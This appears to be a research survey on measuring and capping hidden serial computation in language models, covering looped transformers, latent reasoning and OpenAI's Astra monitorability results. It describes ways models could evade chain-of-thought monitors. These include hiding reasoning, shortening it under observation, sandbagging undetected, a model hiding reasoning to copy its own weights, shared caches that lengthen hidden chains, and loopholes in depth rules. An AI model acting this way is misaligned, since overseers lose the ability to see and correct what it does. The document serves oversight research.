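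The detailed count for one of those 22 layers is 73 steps, compared with 169 in DeepMind's hand calculation. Attention takes 45 of the 73: 10 to compute the vectors for the lookup, 9 to compare them, 2 to scale the results, 10 to mix the values from 512 tokens, 1 to divide by the total, 10 to convert the result back to full width, and 3 to normalize it and add it to the running vector. The feed-forward block takes the other 28.

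Sheffield and colleagues save steps by merging small operations, running normalization in parallel, and packing numbers together. Gemma stores its numbers in 16 bits, so each gate input can hold two, and the first round of a sum can combine four at once.

The circuit has to compute essentially the same function as the network, apart from details such as rounding. A developer can't report the depth of a shallower model that gets the same benchmark scores.

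### The depth of current models

No open-weight chain-of-thought model has an NLS depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. They don't know the depths of the leading closed models but would be surprised if any were more than twice as deep. Depth has grown slowly because developers have mostly made models wider, added experts and let them write longer reasoning. Among open models, depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters that each token uses. By a common rule of thumb, that number should rise with the square root of training compute, so depth should rise with the eighth root. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year, so depth should grow about 1.22-fold (5^(1/8)) a year and double every three to four years.

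DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 61 layers, and each runs a small normalization procedure twice. The procedure repeats the same adjustment many times, so each run adds about 100 steps to the model's depth, for a total of about 12,200. It takes in only 16 numbers and uses no learned parameters, so it can't contain dangerous reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues call counting these steps a flaw in their definition. A gate with two 256-bit inputs could do the whole procedure in one step. But gates that large could also absorb small pieces of the learned network, unless the rule treated the parameters as inputs instead of building them into the gates. Normalizing a larger table would require even larger gates.

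The normalization may not be the whole explanation. Sheffield and colleagues report that without it, the longest remaining path is only 25% shorter. The full depth is at least 12,200 steps, so more than 9,000 remain. Their formula gives about 5,400 steps for an ordinary 61-layer transformer with a width of 8,192 and a context of a million tokens, which suggests that something else in the design adds depth.

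Kimi-K3, another Chinese open-weight model, gets its depth from a different mechanism, Kimi Delta Attention, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of looking up each earlier token as ordinary attention does. As with Mamba, a parallel version exists but needs extra steps. Sheffield and colleagues think the higher figure reflects a somewhat greater risk for overseers, although they would worry more if Kimi-K3 had reached the same depth by stacking ordinary layers. They accept that NLS depth overstates the risk for both models, but the overstatement is small compared with the effect of long latent reasoning.

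### Text that has lost its meaning

The rule's main weakness is that it classifies text by its origin. Reinforcement learning can make a chain of thought drift into clipped phrases, mixed languages or private shorthand that nobody can follow. The rule still counts this text as readable, so the model's NLS depth doesn't change. An agent could therefore plan at length in visible text that its overseers can't understand and have the same reported depth as an agent that writes clear English.

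Sheffield and colleagues accepted this drawback deliberately, because a company has to choose an architecture before it can see what the trained model will write, and they know of no training method that would definitely keep the writing in English without raising serious doubts about its honesty. DeepMind's researchers had suggested counting text as readable only if training applied little pressure beyond imitating or pleasing people. Applying that to current models would require deciding how much reinforcement learning is too much, which Sheffield and colleagues preferred not to do. They also suspect that researchers will find it easier to keep a model's text legible and honest if the model's depth stays low.

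Text can count as a checkpoint under this rule even if it is hard to follow. For example, text diffusion models that pass only a draft from one round to the next, with no hidden vectors, have the NLS depth of a single round. Sheffield and colleagues suspect that people would find these drafts harder to follow than a normal chain of thought, because the model revises the whole passage at once. They say a stricter definition that counts such models as deep might be reasonable. Developers can also train an ordinary model to do the work of several written steps in one pass, which makes its text less revealing without changing its depth.

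### Alternative rules

One stricter rule would limit how much text a pass can produce. Sheffield and colleagues think a sentence at a time would be fine, but a model that produces 10,000 tokens at once might express itself in ways that people can't track, even if every token is a word. The limit might be only a small burden on developers. It could also backfire, because restricting the text creates an incentive during training to pack extra meaning into each token.

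The rule could also replace its conditions about training with an information limit, so that any point where the model passes on only a few bits counts as readable. This would need far less human judgment, and it would classify both Coconut and diffusion models as deep. But it would also count abstract chain of thought as readable, because its invented tokens carry as few bits as words do. Caching creates another loophole. One enormous pass could compute thousands of bits and store them, and the next several thousand passes could release them one token at a time with almost no further computation. To block this, the rule could cap total bits relative to total computation, or cap the computation used for any one token at some multiple of the average.

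Requiring the chain of thought to stay legible would address what overseers need. But it would also give companies an incentive to train the text to look like clean English, which could make it a less accurate record of the model's reasoning. A company also couldn't know its model's depth in advance, since it couldn't predict how much correction the text would need. Sheffield and colleagues weakly oppose this option, but they allow that the drift away from legible English may come from fairly mild pressures, in which case a light correction might keep the text legible without making it misleading.

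A rule could also require paraphrase invariance, which is a repeated form of the rewording test that DeepMind's researchers suggested. Another model rewrites the reasoning after every step, or every few steps, and the original model has to continue from the rewritten version without performing worse or behaving differently. A strong paraphraser removes anything that has no clear meaning to people. For example, it can replace an unexplained 20-digit number with a random one.

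The paraphrasing has to be frequent. If it happens only after a long stretch of text, the model could do several steps in coded text and then write the result in plain words. The paraphraser would remove the code but keep the result. An agent that writes only its subgoals has the same problem, because a paraphraser can reword each subgoal but can't change the latent steps that led to it.

Frequent rewriting takes a lot of compute because the software has to recompute the key-value cache each time. The test can also miss rare events, such as a model hiding its reasoning only once, to copy its own weights. A weak paraphraser may overlook hidden content, and a strong one, such as a copy of the model under test, might collude with that model.

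The evidence on whether current models would pass is mixed. Sheffield and colleagues cite experiments in which rewording moderately reduced performance, for instance by removing words that express doubt. They also cite a test in Anthropic's report on its Claude Mythos Preview model, in which paraphrased reasoning was about as useful as the original for training a base model. But that test didn't measure whether a model can continue from paraphrased reasoning partway through a problem.

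A model could pass a test of paraphrase invariance and still be unreadable. For example, a developer could train a small model to encode any string of bits in sentences so that the bits survive rewording, and then use those sentences to carry a reasoning model's vectors. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies measure paraphrase invariance, but not as a substitute for the ban on reinterpreting tokens.

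Companies could also ignore architecture and directly test what a model can do without writing. This is closer to what overseers care about, but the results depend on how much the testers train the model on the test tasks. Heavy training may teach it new abilities, while light training may miss abilities it already has, including any it conceals. Nobody can run such a test before the model exists, so Sheffield and colleagues recommend it as a complement to NLS depth.

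### Where a numerical limit could go

Sheffield and colleagues don't propose a maximum depth. The numbers that other researchers have suggested use different units.

Fabien Roger set out his limit of 100,000 serial operations in *Will early transformative AIs primarily use text to store intermediate thoughts*. He meant it to settle a forecasting question about whether the first AI systems to speed up AI research dramatically would reason mainly in text, not to serve as a safety threshold. He counts only "heavy" operations such as matrix multiplications, with two in each attention block and two in each feed-forward block. One pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, takes about 400 of these, so the limit allows about 250 passes in a row. He estimates that a human brain could do 100,000 serial operations in 100 seconds if each neuron took a millisecond to respond.

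Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, objected that this is a poor definition of reasoning in vectors and put the relevant scale in the hundreds. He was probably counting layers, since ordinary models already perform hundreds of operations per pass. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* gives a figure of 10,000 operations, which falls between the two, though it counts five operations per layer where Roger counts four.

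The NLS formula gives GPT-3 a depth of about 8,100, because it has 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and a context of 2,048 tokens. That makes a rough conversion possible:

| Limit or comparison | Passes of GPT-3 | Approximate NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Roger: 100,000 operations | 250 | 2,000,000 |
| *13 Arguments*: 10,000 operations | 21 | 170,000 |
| Irving: hundreds, taken here as 300 layers | 3 | 25,000 |
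| Upper bound for current open models | 2 | 17,000 |

An agent could therefore stay within Roger's limit with hidden chains more than 100 times as long as those of any open model. A limit of 300 layers would be only about 50% above the depth of the deepest open models and might already exclude some closed ones.

Almost any limit between these extremes would separate today's transformers from an agent that reasons in vectors for a whole task. The 9,300-step model in the earlier example would reach 9.3 million steps after 1,000 latent steps. Short latent budgets are harder to classify because the depth they add depends on the network. If the software clears the latent entries from the cache at each checkpoint, eight latent steps between checkpoints allow a hidden chain of about 17,600 steps on Gemma 3 1B and 83,700 on the larger model. Under a limit of 35,000 steps, roughly twice the depth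 of the deepest open models, Gemma 3 1B could take 16 latent steps between checkpoints and the larger model only two.

Choosing among such limits requires evidence about which harmful plans become possible at which depth, and very little exists. Joey Yudelson roughly estimates that six to eight times as many layers would double a model's ability to evade monitors on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage. He extrapolated from experiments on what models can do without writing out their reasoning.

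A company could instead watch for sudden changes in depth. At the growth rate above, a new design that doubles a model's depth increases it as much in one release as ordinary scaling would in three to four years. Redwood Research's disclosure proposal is similar in that a significant increase in depth could trigger an outside review.

### Reporting and outside checks

Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) calls on AI companies to report the rough distribution of opaque serial depth across their near-frontier models and to have third parties verify the figures. A near-frontier model is any general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. This includes internal prototypes that a company never intends to release, because a company can drop an insufficiently readable architecture more easily early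 in its research, and outside scientists need to understand new designs before they spread. The proposal exempts specialized image generators.

Ideally, each report would give the greatest depth of any near-frontier model in more than trivial use, as well as the depth of the models that staff use most. Sheffield and colleagues also consider the greatest depth used in practice the most important figure. In some designs, the number of loops or latent steps varies between problems. An agent that takes two latent steps on most problems and 500 on a few has a low average, but a long hidden plan could form in those few cases. The greatest depth at which a model still performs well would also be useful, because a company could raise the setting after it files the report.

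Companies treat their architectures as trade secrets, and a depth figure alone would tell outsiders little, because they couldn't check how carefully the company had simplified the circuit. Redwood Research therefore suggests reporting depth as a multiple of an open-weight model's depth, using the same method and simplifications for both. DeepMind's figures for Gemma 3 suggest that this works for models of similar design, because DeepMind's two methods gave different totals but nearly the same ratios between models.

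The multiple is less reliable if either model contains an operation that the method counts badly, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's normalization. The comparison model's architecture also has to be public. Outsiders can't turn OpenAI's statement that GPT-6 Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's into a number, because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's architecture.

Redwood Research thinks it could be enough for third parties to interview employees and offer them a channel for reporting false statements, without seeing the architecture. The company would publish its method of calculation, with trade secrets removed, and apply it to open-weight models, where anyone could check the results.

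Interviews are better at catching lies than mistakes, since employees can honestly overlook a hidden path. In the September version of its rule, Redwood Research said that a looped transformer that repeats its whole pass k times is k times as deep as an ordinary one. In the November version, Sheffield and colleagues added that loops at different depths share a key-value cache in some looped designs, so the hidden chain grows with every token the model writes. The specialists who wrote the rule left this out at first, so a company's staff could miss it too.

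An auditor would learn more by asking specific questions about the software that runs the model, such as how many latent steps or loops it allows, whether it clears latent entries from the cache at each text checkpoint, and whether the deployed settings match the reported ones. Someone with access to that software could check the answers directly, but the agent's text alone would not be enough, because the same words can come from a short hidden chain or a long one.

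Depth also misses some hidden communication between agents. Agents that read parts of one another's caches could exchange a lot of information while the longest chain grew only slightly, so Redwood Research wants companies to disclose such links, along with any shared memories stored as vectors. Sheffield and colleagues suggest an additional measure, the largest amount of computation in any group of models that interact without readable text. A group of agents that exchange vectors would score far higher on this measure than one agent working alone.

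Because NLS depth doesn't cover text that has become illegible, Redwood Research also wants companies to publish evidence about how well monitors can follow their models. In one proposed test, a model works on an ordinary task while secretly pursuing a harmful one, and a monitor that reads the chain of thought tries to catch it. Testers would first simply tell the model to avoid detection, then train it to evade the monitor. Outside experts would see the unredacted results and run their own experiments, perhaps every six months.

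Redwood Research also proposes that each company publish a policy on how it trades performance against readability and reveal roughly what share of its research computing and staff goes to high-depth designs. It acknowledges that companies would have to give up some intellectual property, and its proposal includes no way to make them comply.

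## Looped transformers and GPT-6 Astra: limiting passes per token

Among designs with hidden computation, the looped transformer has the limit that is simplest to state, because one number, the loop count, sets most of its depth. An ordinary transformer gets deeper only when its developer adds layers, which takes more parameters and a new training run. A trained looped transformer can repeat the same layers four times or forty before it emits a token. Developers can easily set a cap on the loop count or raise it later.

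### How a looped transformer works

Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a looped language model called Huginn to test whether a model could improve by computing longer instead of writing more. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight layers: two opening layers, a block of four that repeats, and two closing layers. It produces a token as follows:

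1. The opening layers read the text and turn it into a set of vectors, e, with one vector for each token.
2. The software fills a second set of vectors, the state s₀, with random numbers.
3. The repeated block R takes in e and the current state and puts out a new state. It does this r times, so that sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1 to r.
4. The closing layers turn the last state, s_r, into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

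The hidden chain for one token runs through 2 + 4r + 2 layers, where r is the number of loops. One loop gives 8 layers, and 32 loops give 132, which is more than a typical frontier model has.

The block receives e again in every loop. Geiping and colleagues compare the looping to a procedure that starts from a random guess and improves it in small steps by checking it against data. The procedure has to use the data at every step, because otherwise its answer would depend only on the initial guess. They also wanted the starting point to hardly matter, so they initialize the state with random numbers. When they restarted the trained model from different random states, it moved through similar sequences of states each time.

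Huginn's training software drew a random loop count for each small batch of text. The counts averaged about 32, with most below that and a few far above it. This trained the block to be useful at many different loop counts, and the closing layers to make a sensible prediction from the state after almost any loop. To save memory, the software calculated gradients only through the last eight loops. Huginn trained on 795 billion tokens, a large share of them code and mathematics.

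### How ability changes with the loop count

Geiping and colleagues then ran the trained model with different loop counts on standard multiple-choice tests. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. The ARC challenge set contains harder school science questions, and MMLU covers academic subjects. Random guessing scores 25% on each test.

| Loops | Layers per token | HellaSwag | ARC challenge | MMLU |
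|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 29.3% | 24.1% | 23.6% |
| 4 | 20 | 36.1% | 23.0% | 23.3% |
| 8 | 36 | 45.1% | 32.5% | 24.9% |
| 16 | 68 | 48.7% | 34.4% | 29.2% |
| 32 | 132 | 65.2% | 38.2% | 31.4% |

The gap was widest on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. When given worked examples in the prompt and allowed to write out its reasoning, Huginn solved 42% of them at 32 loops and none at one loop. Its one-loop scores hardly changed between 180 billion and 800 billion training tokens, so nearly everything it learned in that stretch depended on running the block repeatedly.

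These figures overstate how much a cap of four loops would lower scores. Huginn was trained with about 32 loops and then run with four, whereas a developer capping loops at four would train the model that way. A better estimate comes from a second network that Geiping and colleagues trained on the same text with a single pass through the block. After 180 billion tokens, it solved 2.2% of the GSM8K problems, against 10.2% for Huginn at the same stage of training. On the ARC challenge set, the single-pass network scored 27.0% and Huginn 29.2%, so looping helped more on GSM8K, where problems take several steps.

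Even this comparison holds only the parameters and the training text equal. At 32 loops, Huginn ran the equivalent of 132 layers for every token, while its twin ran eight. The researchers estimate that training Huginn took about as much raw computation as training an ordinary transformer with 32 billion parameters, so a developer with that much computation could have trained a larger ordinary model. OLMo 2, an ordinary open model with seven billion parameters and five times as much training text as Huginn, solved 66% of the GSM8K problems.

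The number of loops after which performance stops improving varies. On the ARC challenge set, Huginn's score leveled off after 8 to 12 loops when the prompt contained only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Geiping and colleagues conclude that the model uses extra loops to get more out of its input. If this carries over to larger models, a cap on loops would limit agents most, because their prompts are full of logs, files and earlier results. The exact leveling-off points are uncertain, though. The paper describes HellaSwag as close to its peak after eight loops, but its table lists scores of 45% at eight loops and 65% at 32.

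There is limited evidence for more than 32 loops. Huginn reached 47% on GSM8K at 64 loops, but Geiping and colleagues had also averaged the weights from the last part of training, and the published figures don't separate the effect of the averaging from that of the extra loops.

Later designers chose far fewer loops. Ouro, a looped language model from 2025, runs its layers four times. Loopie, from July 2026, runs them twice. It is much larger than Huginn, with 20 billion parameters in a mixture-of-experts design that uses about two billion for each token. One reason for low loop counts is speed. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), a paper on looped models that write code, notes that every additional loop is another full pass through the shared block, which multiplies the time the model takes per token. Astral Codex Ten points out that when a developer has a fixed amount of computing power, each extra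 loop may improve the next token but leaves less compute for writing further tokens. On this view, a company would settle on a moderate loop count for commercial reasons, even if nobody asked it to protect the chain of thought. That could change if looping took less compute.

### Why more loops can stop helping

Looped models are also hard to train. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector, which must not grow out of control. *Loop-μP* (2026) measured this growth in untrained networks. With N separate copies of a 12-layer network stacked together, the vector stayed at a steady size when each layer's contribution was divided by the square root of N. Running one copy N times required dividing by N instead, so four loops need contributions a quarter of the usual size, while four separate copies need half. Separate layers start with unrelated random weights, so their contributions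 partly cancel, but a repeated layer tends to push the vector the same way every time.

Geiping and colleagues lost two large training runs to problems of this kind. In one, every loop made the vectors for different tokens more alike, until every token in the text had the same vector and the model stopped improving. In the other, the model did equally well with one loop or 32 because it had learned early on to ignore the state from the previous loop. They fixed both problems with a different arrangement of normalizations and a lower learning rate. The second failure shows that a reported depth can overstate the depth a model uses, since that network was nominally 132 layers deep but made no use of the extra depth.

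A model that trains well may still fail when it runs for more loops than it did in training. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) trained a looped attention block with a fixed number of loops, froze its weights, and ran it for more loops on harder problems about graphs, which are networks of points and links. A problem counted as solved only if the model labeled everything correctly. The extra loops helped only up to a point beyond the training count. *Loop-μP* similarly cites work on language models in which accuracy rises up to the loop count used in training.

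Results can also differ between training runs of the same model design. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) trained networks to add binary numbers, then tested them on longer numbers than they had seen. Some looped networks stayed accurate far beyond the training lengths, while others with the same design collapsed soon after. The standard deviation of their accuracy on the longer numbers was 0.087 with 20 loops and 0.122 when the loop count matched the length of the number. For ordinary transformers with 3 and 60 layers, it was 0.009 and 0.005, but those networks all did badly. The scoring favored the looped networks by picking the loop with the best accuracy after the fact, which a user couldn't do.

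*Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (2026) gives conditions under which a model could loop indefinitely without overthinking, the term researchers use for getting worse with more loops. The looped block needs a fixed point, which is a state that it returns unchanged. Nearby states have to drift toward that point, the point has to depend on the input, and small changes in the network's weights must not destroy it. Once a token's state has settled at a fixed point, further loops are harmless but do no more reasoning. For overseers, this means that the number of layers can overstate the amount of hidden reasoning. A model that loops 200 times but settles after 20 has a real hidden chain of about 20 loops.

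### What the state shows after each loop

Huginn's closing layers learned to work at many loop counts, so the software can apply them after every loop to find which token the model would write if it stopped there. To save computation, Geiping and colleagues compare the predicted probabilities after each loop with those from the loop before, and the model writes its token once the difference falls below a small threshold. This lowered Huginn's score on a conversation test only from 5.63 to 5.56. Huginn took 3.5 more loops on average for questions about moral scenarios than for high-school mathematics.

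To track how the state moved, the researchers also ran one question for 128 loops, treated the last state as the destination, and measured each earlier state's distance from it. The state took longest to settle at the key words of the question and at the start of the model's answer. For many tokens, the state simply approached its destination. For some it circled, as with the "3" in a word problem about a three-egg omelette. For others it drifted steadily in one direction, which Geiping and colleagues think the model could use to count loops.

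An overseer can learn from this where the model did more computation, but not what it computed. Reading a predicted token after each loop comes closer to showing the content, and people who tried it on Huginn and Ouro got recognizable words, but the words added little. In an informal test on the 2.6-billion-parameter Ouro model, the predicted token was the same after every loop more than 95% of the time, and many of the remaining changes were changes of phrasing. A monitor could use these predictions to find the few places where extra loops altered the output, but it would see only a sequence of single tokens there, with no explanation of why one replaced another.

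The next loop receives the block's whole state, which in Huginn has 5,280 numbers for each token, rather than these readouts. The predicted word is a summary of that state that the software makes separately. A readout can give a monitor more information, but it doesn't shorten the chain of hidden computation.

### What OpenAI has disclosed about Astra

The Information, a technology news site, reported at the start of September 2026 that Astra uses recurrent depth, another name for looping, citing a person with knowledge of the model's development. According to the main passages of the report, reprinted in the critical essay *Astra is hard to monitor*, the technique improves the model's answers by processing the same text several times, and models that use it will reveal less of their thinking. The site also reported that this wasn't necessarily a significant issue with Astra itself, but that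 people inside and outside OpenAI feared what would happen if developers took the technique further. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, writes that only a portion of the architecture loops, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible.

Pachocki replied within hours that the "depth of the computation graph" for OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He did not give a loop count or a number of layers. He said he wanted to prevent confused reporting from setting off a race toward designs that cannot be monitored. Kahn reports that Pachocki also promised to share more about the architecture later.

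Anything more specific is inference. Astral Codex Ten explains Pachocki's claim with 120 layers for GPT-4 and 180 for Astra, but both numbers are only illustrative. You also can't work out the number of loops from a depth ratio. If GPT-4 had 120 layers, a factor of two would allow up to 240, and a developer could reach 240 with a 120-layer network that runs twice, a 60-layer network that runs four times, or a 40-layer block that runs five times between 20 opening and 20 closing layers. A week after the story broke, Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (2026) still referred to "architecture rumors".

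OpenAI has since published a safety report on the model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The revisions it lists up to September 29 concern alignment tests, health benchmarks and related products, not the architecture. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring is "progressively diminishing".

If Pachocki's figure is accurate, Astra is still far shallower than an agent that reasons in vectors for a whole task. But a depth figure works as a limit only if it continues to hold and includes every hidden path. How far Pachocki's figure meets these conditions depends on how OpenAI trained the loops, what stretch of computation the figure covers, and how the cache is designed.

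### Whether the loop count can rise after training

Huginn's loop count is a software input, and raising it from 4 to 32 took no new training. A developer could release a model at four loops, report its depth accurately, and increase the count the next day. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research raised this concern about Astra, warning that if OpenAI pushed the technique further, it would have the option to increase the looping massively.

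Whether a developer can usefully raise the loop count depends on the counts used in training. Huginn could run at 32 loops because its training included such counts. A model trained only with two loops might do no better with four, or might fail, as some of the binary-addition networks did. The developer would then have to train it further to benefit from more loops, but this is still less work than building a deeper network from scratch and needs no new parameters.

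Pachocki's statement covers only "present" models and gives no range of loop counts for training. A developer that wanted to show its cap was more than an easily changed setting could publish the model's accuracy at loop counts above the limit. If accuracy levels off or falls at those higher counts, the company has little to gain by raising the limit. If accuracy keeps rising, the company will face pressure to raise it when competitors release better models.

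Some designs vary the loop count from token to token, as Huginn does when it stops early, so a cap has to apply to the highest count the software permits, not the average.

Experts disagree about how far developers will go. Kahn found that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, which they expect other companies to follow and extend. Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be violating one of the industry's few red lines. Others pointed out that researchers had known about looped transformers for years, and that training difficulties make something like 100 passes per token unlikely. The low counts in Ouro and Loopie fit that view but don't settle the matter, because both models are small compared with frontier systems and nobody has published a test of high loop counts at that scale.

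### Caches that link late loops to early ones

A cap on loops per token limits the depth of a whole rollout only if no late loop passes its result to an early loop of a later token. In an ordinary transformer, the order of the layers guarantees this, so the longest hidden chain in a rollout is no deeper than one pass. Depth per token and depth per rollout are therefore the same for GPT-4, but they can be very different for a looped model. Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 could plausibly refer to either depth.

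The difference comes from the key-value cache. *LoopCoder-v2* describes the standard arrangement, in which each layer stores a separate entry for every loop. Memory use therefore grows with the loop count, and the paper warns that too many loops make many such models impractical on devices with limited memory. At 32 loops, Huginn would store 128 sets of entries for its repeated block, compared with four for a single pass. This gives developers a strong practical reason to let loops share entries.

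Consider a model with one block of 50 layers that runs twice for each token. Suppose first that it keeps separate entries:

- For the first token, loop 1 stores its entries and passes its state to loop 2, which stores its own. The chain is 100 layers long.
- For the second token, loop 1 looks up the first token's loop-1 entries, and loop 2 looks up the loop-2 entries. Each lookup reaches a vector computed at the same height in the stack or lower.

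No lookup sends anything downward, so the longest chain stays at 100 layers however many tokens the model writes.

Now suppose the software halves the memory by keeping only one set of entries per token, so that loop 2 overwrites what loop 1 stored. Loop 1 of the second token then reads the first token's loop-2 entries. For example, a result that took the first token a loop and a half to compute enters the second token halfway through loop 1. The computation continues through the rest of loop 1 and half of loop 2, where the software stores the new result for loop 1 of the third token to read. Each further token adds 50 layers to the chain, so after n tokens the longest chain is 50 × (n + 1) layers.

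| Tokens written | Separate entries for each loop | One shared entry |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 layers | 100 layers |
| 2 | 100 layers | 150 layers |
| 10 | 100 layers | 550 layers |
| 1,000 | 100 layers | 50,050 layers |

Every token in the second case still takes only two loops, so the reported depth per token would be 100 layers for both models. That model also has to keep writing, since the chain lengthens only as tokens appear. But the reasoning no longer has to pass through the words, which could be filler without affecting this path.

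Huginn has a version of this shortcut. Geiping and colleagues set a cache budget of k entries, and loop i reads and writes the entry numbered i mod k, the remainder when i is divided by k. With a budget of 16, loop 17 overwrites the entry from loop 1. With a budget of four and 32 loops, loop 1 of each new token reads entries that loop 29 wrote for the tokens before it. The chain can then grow by 28 loops, or 112 layers, with each token, reaching about 112,000 layers after 1,000 tokens. The shortcut did not reduce the model's conversation quality, which scored 5.86 with a budget of four and 5.63 in the standard setup.

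Another of Huginn's options has the same effect more directly. The software can start each token from the previous token's final state instead of a random one. This saved one or two loops per token, and it turns the whole rollout into a single chain that grows by the full 32 loops with each token. Geiping and colleagues presented both options as efficiency gains that needed no retraining, and a company might come across them in the same way.

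NLS depth, Redwood Research's measure, counts the path whether or not the model uses it, so a long path doesn't prove long reasoning. Huginn's training used neither shortcut, so the model never learned to build up a plan across tokens in this way. The software also processes all the tokens of a prompt together, one loop at a time. Each loop reads cache entries from that same loop, so the chain lengthens only over text that the model writes. But reinforcement learning with a shared cache in place could reward a model for any use of the longer chain that improved its answers.

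Developers can save memory without opening this path, for example by keeping only the entries from loop 1 and letting loop 2 read them. A late loop that reads an early result does not lengthen the longest chain. For a limit to hold, no loop may read an entry that a later loop wrote, and no token may start from an earlier token's final state.

Astra's cache design is not public. If Pachocki's figure refers to a whole rollout, it excludes any growing chain of hidden computation, and the cap holds as stated. If it refers to a single token, it would also be true of a model with a shared cache, and would not limit the hidden depth of a long task.

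### What OpenAI measured in Astra

OpenAI tested how well monitors can detect misbehavior in Astra and found a substantial decline from its earlier models. One monitor had access only to the model's written reasoning, one only to its actions, and one to both. OpenAI runs the last kind on Astra in deployment. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card's finding that this monitor also did significantly worse with Astra than with the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most output lengths. Tomek Korbak, an OpenAI researcher, maintained that monitors with access to both still work reliably in practice.

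Several results suggest how the decline comes about:

- Astra writes less reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. When OpenAI only told it that a monitor was watching, it sometimes shortened its reasoning disproportionately while it misbehaved, and occasionally escaped the monitor that reads reasoning alone.
- It follows instructions about its own reasoning far better. OpenAI asked models to obey constraints on how they write their chains of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%.
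- On instruction, it can deliberately do badly in a test without the monitor noticing. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to catch Astra reliably if the model tried this covertly.
- It can do much more with no written reasoning at all, including tasks that demand an immediate numerical answer.

When OpenAI gave Astra secret mathematical side tasks, the model failed to hide the necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and a monitor that looked for the tasks found them every time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) infers that the risk of evasion may be mostly confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* disputes this inference. A plotter can still write down train schedules in a notebook that the secret police will read, as long as nothing in it mentions the plot. Written reasoning can likewise help with a harmful task without containing anything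 incriminating, so the risk extends beyond tasks that a model can do without writing out any reasoning. The objection applies equally to a hybrid agent that writes truthful but bland subgoals.

In most of these tests, the model was told to evade monitoring. When OpenAI tested Astra without such instructions, it misbehaved less than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the company's main reason for releasing it. Some of that evidence comes from reading the chain of thought, so its reliability depends on how informative the chain of thought is.

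OpenAI doesn't think looping caused the decline, although looping lets a model do more before it writes anything. The company is "quite confident" that the improved control over written reasoning is not differentially due to any architectural changes. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning, which hadn't happened with earlier models, and that it went along with the ability to work without written reasoning. Korbak attributes the overall decline to a jump in intelligence, not to the architecture or direct pressure on the chain of thought.

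The correlation OpenAI reports doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Pachocki says better pretraining made models smarter without written reasoning, but extra depth could have the same effect. If looping made Astra better at working without written reasoning, and this made its reasoning harder to monitor, OpenAI would see the same correlation.

*Astra is hard to monitor* argues that something beyond general capability must be involved, because the decline is much larger than earlier trends would predict. It notes that in March OpenAI had reported that reinforcement learning reduces a model's control over its reasoning, the reverse of what happened with Astra. The possible causes it lists include looping, accidental training pressure on the chain of thought, and pretraining data that now contains many descriptions of how companies monitor their models. Pachocki also attributes the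 decline partly to reasoning models mixing their thinking with messages to people, other AI systems and tools. Much of this communication has to be supervised, which blurs the line between reasoning that training leaves alone and output that it corrects.

To test how much the looped architecture contributes, OpenAI could train two smaller models on the same data, one with loops and one without, match them for overall ability, and run the same monitoring tests on both. It could also run Astra at a lower loop count, if the model still works there, and see whether its control over its reasoning falls. The published results show that Astra, which reportedly uses a small amount of looping, is harder to monitor than its predecessor, but they don't show how much of the difference a stricter cap on loops would have prevented.

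## Short latent spans between written reasoning steps

A looped transformer does extra hidden computation before each token it writes. Other models keep the ordinary stack of layers but replace whole steps of written reasoning with latent steps, so the natural limit is a cap on latent steps per span. Researchers have mostly tried this on models that answer one question at a time. Such questions are far simpler than an agent's work, but they let researchers vary that cap and count how many answers stay correct.

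### Coconut's training schedule

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar et al., 2024) introduced Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". The model writes normally until a marker opens latent mode, then takes latent steps until a second marker returns it to text.

A pretrained model has never received its own final vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues introduced them gradually:

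1. They trained the model on questions with complete written solutions.
2. They deleted the first written step of every solution and put c latent steps in its place.
3. They deleted the second written step, added c more latent steps, and continued until no written steps remained.

At each stage, training scored the model only on the text that was left, so a latent vector only had to help the model predict what came next, not summarize the sentence it replaced. Without this gradual schedule, a model trained from the start with latent steps in place of all the written ones solved 14.4% of the GSM8K word problems, slightly fewer than a model trained to answer immediately.

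The base model was GPT-2, a 12-layer model from 2019. Hao and colleagues tried a small classifier that let the model decide when to leave latent mode, but a constant length worked about as well, so they used that. The budget is therefore a number set in the code to match the training schedule, and it was six latent steps in these tests. ProsQA is a set of logic puzzles about invented creatures, in which the model must find a path through linked statements such as "every vumpus is a lempus".

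| Version of GPT-2 | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | ProsQA accuracy | ProsQA tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 25.0 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Immediate answer | 16.5% | 2.2 | 76.7% | 8.2 |
| Coconut, six latent steps | 34.1% | 8.2 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
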